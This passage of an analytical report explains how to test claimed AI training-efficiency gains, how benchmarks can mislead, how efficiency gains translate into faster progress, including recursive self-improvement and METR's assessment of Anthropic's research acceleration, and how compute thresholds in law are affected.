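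*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, September 2026) reports a new round, which covered only the track without tuning for each task. The round compared 13 entries on nine tasks, including training a small language model. Schedule-Free AdamW won again, although it reached only six of the nine targets.

AdEMAMix, the version of AdamW with an additional slow average, officially came second. Its settings phased in this average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks last only 8,000 to 113,000 steps. The slow average therefore had almost no effect, and the second-place entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW.

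Muon came sixth, but would have come first if every target had been 12% easier. Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers, and Muon was the fastest when they chose the best settings for each task. Two Muon entries in the competition scored 0.28 and 0.42. Most of the difference came from their settings and the rest from their software, so an optimizer's name alone doesn't identify what a test measured.

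A win in AlgoPerf is good evidence that a method works on varied tasks without much tuning. But the tasks are small. The language model task has a basic time limit of about nine hours on four A100 chips, so a win does not show that the method will save compute in a run of Beam's size.

#### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Of the three tests, this is the easiest to enter with a new architecture. A record is also stronger evidence than a win over a baseline the inventor set up, because many people have worked to improve the previous record.

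Kasimbeg and colleagues point out that participants can change the architecture and optimizer together, so a record does not show which change helped. They also note that the runs are very short, and an advantage early in training may not last. All the results come from a single small scale, so they can't show how a gain changes with compute.

### A sequence of evidence

A convincing test of an architecture would combine features of all these competitions and add larger runs. The test can proceed in stages, cheapest first, so that most weak claims fail before anyone pays for a large run.

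#### Equal tuning

The team should first decide how many settings to try for each design and from what range. Both designs then get the same number of trials, as in AlgoPerf. This step alone would have removed most of the twofold speed-ups claimed for optimizers. If the new design still wins, its developers can say it beats a well-tuned transformer at that size.

#### Old and new data

New models often combine a new architecture with new training data, and either could account for a speed-up. The team can separate the two effects, as Millidge proposed, by training both the old and new architectures on both the old and new datasets. For HRM-Text, this test would show how much of the claimed saving came from its unusual training data.

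The architecture's gain may differ between the datasets. For instance, a design might help with step-by-step mathematics but make no difference on ordinary web pages. Its developers should then report both results, not just the larger gain.

#### Several scales with error bars

Measuring the gain at several scales shows whether it grows or shrinks as compute increases. Suppose a team measures the gain at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, with a standard error of 10% each time. If the slope α is 0.1, this precision requires measuring the reducible loss to within about 1%. The team then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the gain.

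If the line predicts a gain of 2 at 10²⁵ FLOP, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.4. Adding a measurement at 10²³ narrows the interval to between 1.5 and 2.7. Both intervals hold only if the line stays straight. At this stage, the team can state the gain over the range it tested and give a larger-scale figure only as a projection.

#### A published prediction and a larger run

Before the largest run, the team should publish the loss it expects from each model, with an interval. Otherwise it could adjust the fit after seeing the result, perhaps by leaving out the smallest models, and present the match as a successful prediction.

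Checking the prediction against a larger run also guards against mistaking luck for a better design. A laboratory that tries 50 designs and reports the best has probably chosen one that did well partly by chance, and that luck will not carry over to new runs. If the larger run matches the prediction, the developers have good evidence of a gain at that scale and a reasonable basis for projecting somewhat further.

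#### Post-training and long texts

A saving in pretraining matters only if it persists in the finished model. The team should give the new model and the baseline the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then test them again, because the Muon optimizer's advantage in pretraining sometimes disappeared at this stage. The tests should also include long texts with many similar facts, which are hard for an architecture with a fixed-size memory.

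The team should also measure how much each answer costs to generate. If a design halves the training cost but doubles the running cost, a developer with many users would lose money by adopting it.

#### Outside replication

To verify a claim about training, another team has to train the model again from the published recipe. Testing a finished model confirms only its score. Co-authors from Bielik AI and New York University tested Pathway's BDH-CQ system without access to its parameters and got the same 29.5%. Live Science reports that Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, also replicated the result. These tests make the score credible, but they did not measure the resources used in training. Appen's tests of SubQ had the same limitation.

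### What the evidence would cost

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about what HRM-Text achieved with H100s, and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP costs $139. The cost rises in proportion to compute, so one run each at 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP costs about $154,000 per architecture, with the largest run accounting for 90% of that. At 20 tokens per parameter, the models would range from about 0.9 to 29 billion parameters.

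The table prices one possible version of the whole sequence for two architectures.

| Evidence | Training runs | Cost | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning | For each design, 30 trials at 10²⁰ FLOP and 10 at 10²¹ | $36,000 | A gain over a good baseline at small scale |
| Old and new data | Four combinations at 10²¹, three runs each | $17,000 | A gain from the architecture itself |
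| Several scales | Both designs at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²², three runs each | $93,000 | A trend over a hundredfold range of compute |
| Prediction and larger run | Both designs at 10²³ | $278,000 | A gain at 10²³ and a cautious projection |
| Post-training and long texts | Depends on the intended use | not estimated | A saving that lasts in a usable model |
| Outside replication | Both designs at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²², one run each | $31,000 | A result that others can reproduce |

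The priced steps add up to about $454,000, less than MiniMax spent on M1's reinforcement learning. At the $3 an hour that Pathway assumes for an H200, the total would be about $680,000. Salaries, failed runs and the search for the design would cost extra. Even so, a company that raises tens of millions of dollars because of a new architecture can afford the test.

The sequence of tests above needs about 227,000 chip-hours, and neutral organisations have paid for testing on this scale before. Scoring the first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight chips each, or nearly 400,000 chip-hours, on older hardware.

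Claims of very large speed-ups are cheaper to test than claims of small ones. If a design needs 100 times less compute than a transformer that uses 10²² FLOP, it should reach the same loss with 10²⁰ FLOP. Those two runs cost about $14,000 together, before tuning. Testing a claimed 1.2-fold gain takes many repeated runs, because ordinary variation between runs could hide a gain that small or make one appear where there is none.

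The sequence would still end below frontier scale. Its largest run, at 10²³ FLOP, would use about 1/33 of Beam's pretraining compute, so a claim about models of Beam's size or larger would remain a projection until someone trained one.

### Tests of general and superhuman ability

Some companies claim not only a lower loss but also that their inexpensive model matches the best ones or is a step towards general intelligence. Such claims need tests of what models can do, and a good score on these tests can mislead in several ways.

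A test becomes saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. According to TechRadar, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 97% to 98% on ARC-AGI-1. The test could not show whether a new model that reached 98% equals them in general or is far behind on harder problems. It also could not measure a compute-equivalent gain, because more compute barely raises the old model's score.

Training on a test's format can make a specialised model look efficient. Pathway trained BDH-CQ on large collections of ARC-style puzzles. The model doesn't need to know history, write code or hold a conversation, so it can be very small. Such a model can be useful, but comparing it with a general language model on these puzzles doesn't show how to make a general model more efficient.

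Contamination is more direct, because the test questions themselves end up in the training data. Engdahl and colleagues say they kept the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks out of training. However, they list ConceptARC, another puzzle collection, among their training data and report that the model solved about 60% of the ConceptARC tasks. Unless they kept the test tasks out of training, that score does not show how well the model handles new puzzles.

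They also ran a much better test, which revealed a limit that an average score would have hidden. After training, they wrote a program to generate new puzzles that became harder in controlled steps. BDH-CQ sorted up to five coloured bars by length almost perfectly, but with eight bars it got only 1 of 24 answers right. When one of the worked examples also had eight bars, it got 13 right.

A test result can depend as much on the harness as on the model. The harness is the software that controls what the model sees, how it stores notes and what tools it can use during the test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of interactive games with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

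Both scores are real, but only the one from the standard harness suits a comparison between companies. A developer that tested its new model with its own harness and a rival's model with the standard one could show a 37-point lead even if the models were identical. Running costs also have to be similar, because many models do better when they use more computation on each answer. The top models in TechRadar's comparison cost $0.50 to $0.60 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, several hundred times as much as BDH-CQ.

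No single test can establish general ability. ARC Prize did not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI even after it scored 99.9%. Stronger evidence would come from private tests in many unrelated fields, with questions written after the developer finished collecting training data. The tests should include work that takes people days or weeks, and skilled people should attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. The developer should not have trained the model on the tests' formats.

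Most question sets cannot demonstrate superhuman ability. If experts wrote the answers, a perfect score shows only that the model agrees with them. Better evidence would be wins over the best people in open contests, software-checkable proofs of unproved conjectures, or more accurate forecasts of future events. Early versions of AlphaGo provided such evidence for Go by beating the champions Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017, but a claim of general superhuman ability would need it in many fields at once.

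A claim that such a system took little compute to train also needs a complete count of that compute, including any used for teacher models, generated training data and practice in simulators. A low total for a puzzle solver is not evidence of a low total for a general system. It would be more relevant to show that the new design's scores on a wide range of new tests rise with compute and stay well above a transformer's at every scale.

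### Applying the sequence to a "100× cheaper" claim

In an invented example, a start-up announces a language model that matches a well-known open model at one-hundredth of the cost. The start-up spent $60,000 on the final training run, while the older model cost $6 million. The two models have the same average score on a set of common tests.

The announcement gives costs in dollars, so the first step is to convert them into compute. The start-up paid $2 per chip-hour for chips that averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which gives 4.3 × 10²² FLOP. The older model's developer paid $3 per chip-hour for chips that averaged 3 × 10¹⁴, which gives 2.2 × 10²⁴. Training the older model therefore took about 50 times as much compute, and the start-up's cheaper, faster chips account for the remaining factor of two in cost.

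An outside team then tunes both architectures equally, trains them on both datasets and measures how much compute each combination needs to reach the same test score.

| Architecture | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned transformer | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| New design | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The new data saves the transformer a factor of 10. The new architecture saves a factor of 2 on the old data and 2.5 on the new data. Together, the new data and architecture save a factor of 25, half the announced 50. The remaining factor of 2 could come from the older model's training plan, if its developer used more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal.

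If the new data consists of answers from a larger model, the start-up should also report the compute used to train that model and generate the answers. Other developers could train ordinary transformers on the same answers, so the saving from using them does not depend on the new architecture.

Next, the team measures the architecture's gain on the new data at three scales and finds 2.8 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 2.5 at 10²¹ and 2.2 at 10²². Extrapolating the trend gives a gain of about 1.7 at 10²⁴. With a standard error of 10% on each measurement, the 95% interval runs from about 1.15 to 2.6. The architecture is probably still useful at the older model's scale, but its advantage shrinks as compute grows.

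The same line gives a gain of about 2 at 10²³ FLOP. The start-up can now publish that prediction and pay for the larger runs. If the prediction holds and another laboratory reproduces the smaller runs, the company can claim that its architecture roughly halves pretraining compute at 10²³ FLOP. It can also truthfully say that its final training run cost one-hundredth as much as the older model's. Anyone who adopted the architecture but kept their own data, chips and training plan should expect to cut compute only by about half, and possibly by less in a larger run.

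## How efficiency gains change the pace of AI progress

A developer that halves the compute needed for pretraining can either use less compute or train a better model with the same amount. Leading companies have mostly chosen better models and have also raised their budgets. With compute growing fivefold a year, a twofold efficiency gain brings a given capability about five months closer, a tenfold gain about 17 months and a hundredfold gain about 34 months. These figures are upper limits in practice, because new methods take time to reach large training runs.

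### Effective compute and the conversion to months

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method. With a fivefold gain, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount the reference method would need to match its performance.

Epoch AI points out that distillation does not fit this definition well. A developer that spends the saved compute on more distillation does not get the better model that the multiplication implies.

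To convert a gain into time, we ask how long ordinary growth in compute would take to provide the same increase. If compute grows by a factor g each year, a k-fold gain is worth

t = ln k / ln g

years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6, over which a tenfold gain is worth between 20 and 15 months.

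| Efficiency gain | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2.5× a year | Compute grows 5× and efficiency 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2.5 months | 4.4 months | 1.5 months |
| 2× | 5 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 10× | 17 months | 30 months | 10 months |
| 100× | 34 months | 60 months | 20 months |

The 2.5 in the third column is the yearly growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips. This could become the relevant rate within a few years. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than the world's total supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on chip production once that share is large. Training runs also can't keep getting longer by a factor of 1.4 each year. If compute growth slows, each efficiency gain saves more waiting time.

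The last column compares the gain with progress from all sources, using Epoch's central estimate that methods improve threefold a year. A tenfold gain equals ten months of this combined progress. Even this may overstate the effect of a new architecture, because the threefold trend already includes new architectures. At the threefold rate, better methods produce a tenfold gain every 25 months, so only gains beyond that trend speed up progress.

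The conversion is valid only if the gain holds at frontier scale and developers use the saving to build better models. It also depends on the gain being a single shift, after which progress continues at its old pace. A method with a steeper scaling law changes that pace. In the earlier example with α₁/α₂ = 0.8, a fivefold rise in compute improves the new method as much as a 7.5-fold rise (5^1.25) improves the old one. Each year of compute growth would then bring as much progress as 15 months would with the old method.

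### What followed earlier gains

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two gaming GPUs in about six days and won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. GPUs made arithmetic faster and cheaper but didn't reduce the amount a network needed, so their compute-equivalent gain was 1. GPUs still improved the best AI systems, and they let others catch up quickly because anyone could buy the same cards.

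Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. At that rate, the compute used to train new models would have grown about 32,000-fold over the seven years in which the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold.

The transformer followed the same pattern. Training the largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took over 10,000 times as much. The design was public, so trailing developers benefited too, but its advantage grew with scale, which favoured developers with large budgets.

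Epoch AI estimates that the transformer was worth almost two years of algorithmic progress. At the 2024 study's rate of one halving every eight months, that is less than an eightfold gain, far below the 60- to 77-fold estimates given earlier. Epoch warns that its statistical model cannot reliably measure individual innovations.

The same analysis attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models up to 2023 to more compute and data, and the rest to new algorithms. The share from algorithms seems to have fallen after about 2018, when compute began to grow faster. The transformer could still be important, since without it developers might have had less reason to pay for such large training runs.

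Compute-optimal scaling, or Chinchilla rebalancing, is the simplest case because it required no new chips or layers. Ho and colleagues calculate that it cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the frontier scale of the time, much less than the 18-fold gain that Gundlach's formula gives at 10²⁴ FLOP. When compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 2 to 4 equals 5 to 10 months of growth.

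Any developer could adopt the new balance between model size and training data in its next run, so the rule helped both leading developers and those behind them. It did not reduce the compute used to train frontier models. DeepMind's Chinchilla used about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in the same year, used roughly 35 times as much.

#### DeepSeek and the price of catching up

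McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, reports DeepSeek's claim that its reasoning model R1 cost under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of the reported cost of OpenAI's o1. This matches the $5.576 million figure for DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1. Gavin Baker, an investor quoted by McKenna, argues that a laboratory could train such a model for $6 million only after spending hundreds of millions on research. He also thinks DeepSeek probably needed access to OpenAI's models, in which case part of the saving would come from distillation.

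DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored better on common tests with about a sixth of the compute. That sixfold reduction works out to 2.8-fold a year, almost exactly Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the trend.

DeepSeek mainly caught up with the leading labs, but it published its methods, so those labs could use them too. Investors at first seemed to expect cheaper training to reduce demand for chips, and US technology shares had one of their worst days in recent memory. By 2026, Epoch AI was describing AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. DeepSeek's efficiency didn't bring spending down, but we can't tell how much of the increase it caused, because companies were already increasing their spending before R1 appeared.

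#### Why spending rises

Economists call it a rebound when a gain in efficiency leads people to use more of a resource. If a new method halves the cost of effective compute and a developer responds by buying three times as much, its spending rises by 50%. Developers increase their spending like this when a better model brings in enough additional revenue, or when they fear that rivals will put their own savings into better models.

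*Trends in AI* reports that frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest.

Efficiency gains can also make chips more expensive, because better software makes each chip more valuable and supply takes years to expand. In 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute prices might be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. Strong customer demand would also raise prices, so rising prices alone are weak evidence that algorithms are improving quickly.

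### Why a gain may arrive slowly

A new architecture affects nearly all the software around a model. Developers have to retune their training settings and rewrite the code that divides the model among chips. Google researchers showed large mixture-of-experts layers in language models in 2017, seven years before DeepSeek-V3 used them. The optimizer Muon spread much faster, since an optimizer replaces only one step of training. Muon first set records in small training runs in late 2024, and Kimi K2, a large model trained with a variant of it, was released in July 2025.

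Large runs also make failure expensive. Suppose a run costs $100 million with the current design and $50 million with a new one, but the new design has a 40% chance of failing at the end. If it fails, the developer also has to pay for a run with the current design. The expected cost is then 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 150, or $90 million, so a twofold gain saves only 10% on average. At a 50% chance of failure, it saves nothing, and the developer also risks a long delay.

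Efficiency gains found at small scale may not hold at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, said in a remark quoted by Epoch AI that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Faster pretraining may leave other stages as the bottleneck. Suppose a model takes 12 months from first experiments to release, with four months of research, three of pretraining, three of post-training and two of testing. Making pretraining ten times faster shortens the total to 9.3 months. Post-training still needs new tasks and reliable graders, and some tests take a fixed amount of time regardless of training speed.

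A developer that uses an efficiency gain to train a better model also needs more data. Under compute-optimal scaling, a tenfold increase in effective compute requires roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many tokens. Reflection AI already used each of Beam's tokens 1.7 times on average, so a larger run might have to rely on repeated or synthetic text.

### When AI improves its own training

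AI systems can now help with the research that makes training more efficient. If they help produce a better successor, that successor may speed up research further. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), or a software intelligence explosion when it comes from better methods without additional chips.

Whether the process accelerates depends on the returns to research, r. In a common model, efficiency is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r. Doubling cumulative effort then multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2.

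Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the amount of research per month is proportional to efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative effort then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the pattern is as follows:

- With r = 0.5, the next two doublings take 17 and 24 months, and progress slows down.
- With r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months.
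- With r = 1.5, the next two take 8.5 and 6 months. All further doublings would fit within 41 months of the start, which is impossible in reality, so some limit outside the model must stop the process.

An explosion therefore requires r to stay above 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI's Anson Ho. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a newer economic model of this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), published in the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

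Ho describes two corrections to the estimates that work in opposite directions. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have pointed out that the estimates assume efficiency grows only threefold a year. If it grows tenfold, as Ho guesses, the same research effort produced 2.1 times as much progress on a logarithmic scale (ln 10/ln 3), so r is also 2.1 times as high.

But some of the gains attributed to research in these estimates came from larger training runs. In the earlier example, a developer that never changed its design gained 41% a year over an older method just by quadrupling its compute. If a measured threefold gain included that 41%, research would account for only a factor of 2.1 a year, and r would fall by about a third. With a fixed number of chips, the gains from larger runs would stop.

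#### The need for large experiments

Some researchers object that new ideas need large experiments. A company with a thousand times as many AI researchers and the same chips can think of many more ideas, but it cannot test many more of them. Higher efficiency lets the company reach today's capabilities with smaller runs, but it still needs a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP to find out how a method behaves at that scale.

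Scale-dependent gains make this objection stronger. If the most valuable methods look ordinary in small runs, as the method with the steeper line did at 10¹⁹ FLOP, small experiments won't reveal their value. Some ideas also help only large models. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on GPT-2.

AI researchers might get around this by choosing experiments better or by finding many improvements that work at every scale. They could also improve data, where gains may depend less on scale. Ho suspects that large gains of this kind are hard to find, because human researchers would otherwise have found them. He now considers an explosion less likely than he did before his review, but still sees about a 15% chance that efficiency will improve 100,000-fold in one year.

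### Evidence from Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic tests its models by asking them to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The speed-up rose from about 3-fold with an earlier Claude model to about 52-fold with a later one. This is clear progress at a useful skill, but the size of the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was. Faster code also doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed for training. Engineers at frontier companies have already optimised their software, so there is much less room to speed it up.

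Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) concludes that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code would make each researcher more than twice as productive, but warns that AI may write longer code for the same task and that some of the code may be barely useful. Company-wide research would still speed up less than individual work, because it also depends on compute for experiments.

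In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97.

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that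 AI accounts for about 80% of it.

The main measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, on which its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this result is sensitive to the method. Other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. The 1.4 figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and partly caught up, but it may be too low if those rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests.

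Doubling the pace of progress would require far faster efficiency gains. Suppose compute had been growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew 15-fold. At double the pace, effective compute would grow 15², or 225-fold, a year. If compute still grows fivefold, efficiency must grow 45-fold. At 1.4 times the old pace, efficiency must grow about 9-fold. Training methods alone seem unlikely to raise annual efficiency growth from threefold to 45-fold. Better post-training may raise scores in ways that this simple model does not describe well, and the index covers only tasks that are easy to check.

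Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check and promised a separate analysis from the company, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

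The data also do not show whether progress will keep accelerating. An earlier speed-up looks more like a single change of pace than continuing acceleration. *Trends in AI* shows Epoch's index rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, and the faster rise has been linear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise attributes the acceleration it found in three of four measures to reasoning models. AI assistance may have brought another single change of pace. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months in algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments, but it changed its view several times during the assessment and is not confident in this conclusion.

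### What a verified gain would do to forecasts

Many forecasters start with the amount of compute they think a capability needs, then estimate when developers will have it. Suppose a forecaster believes a capability would take 10³¹ FLOP with 2025 methods. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so effective compute would have to grow about 20,000-fold.

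| Assumption | Years until effective compute is sufficient |
|---|---|
| Compute grows 5× a year, no efficiency gains | 6.2 |
| Efficiency also grows 30% a year, as Cotra assumed | 5.3 |
| Efficiency grows 3× a year | 3.7 |
| Efficiency grows 3× a year, plus an unexpected tenfold gain | 2.8 |

A verified tenfold efficiency gain would bring a forecast like Cotra's forward by less than a year, and a hundredfold gain by about 20 months. The tenfold gain would leave most of the forecast's uncertainty in place. The assumed yearly rate affects the forecast more than one tenfold discovery does, and the estimate of required compute affects it more still, because Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of at least 10¹⁷.

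Forecasts from models with feedback shift more in response to evidence that AI is speeding up research. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, put METR's result into its model. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). According to Globaia, a website that summarises the update, all six forecasters now expect AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

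Their forecast depends on whether each gain speeds up the next. If it does, their model gives four to five years of progress in 2027, measured at the old rate, compared with two years if the pace stays at twice that rate. A new architecture would affect these dates most if it made later research easier, because a one-time saving in compute would only move the starting point.

Experts have found even the current pace hard to predict. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

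### Laws that use compute thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶.

If a new method had a verified tenfold efficiency gain at the scale of today's 10²⁶-FLOP models, training an equally capable model would take 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold. The leading companies would probably still exceed the threshold, because they would use the saved compute to train better models. The law would mostly miss the developers behind them, who could reach today's frontier abilities with a tenth of the compute. At a threefold efficiency gain per year, ordinary progress would have the same effect in about 25 months.

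Regulators could lower the thresholds, but this would also cover less capable models that use older methods. If the EU lowered its threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, its rule would also cover Beam, DeepSeek-V3 and Trinity Large. The EU can also designate individual models below the threshold, which suits an unusually efficient design better than lowering the threshold for every model.

A threshold based on what models can do would not become outdated in this way, but it is harder to apply. Anthropic has its own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. METR could not settle the question even with access to internal data,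 whereas a developer can count its training FLOP fairly easily.
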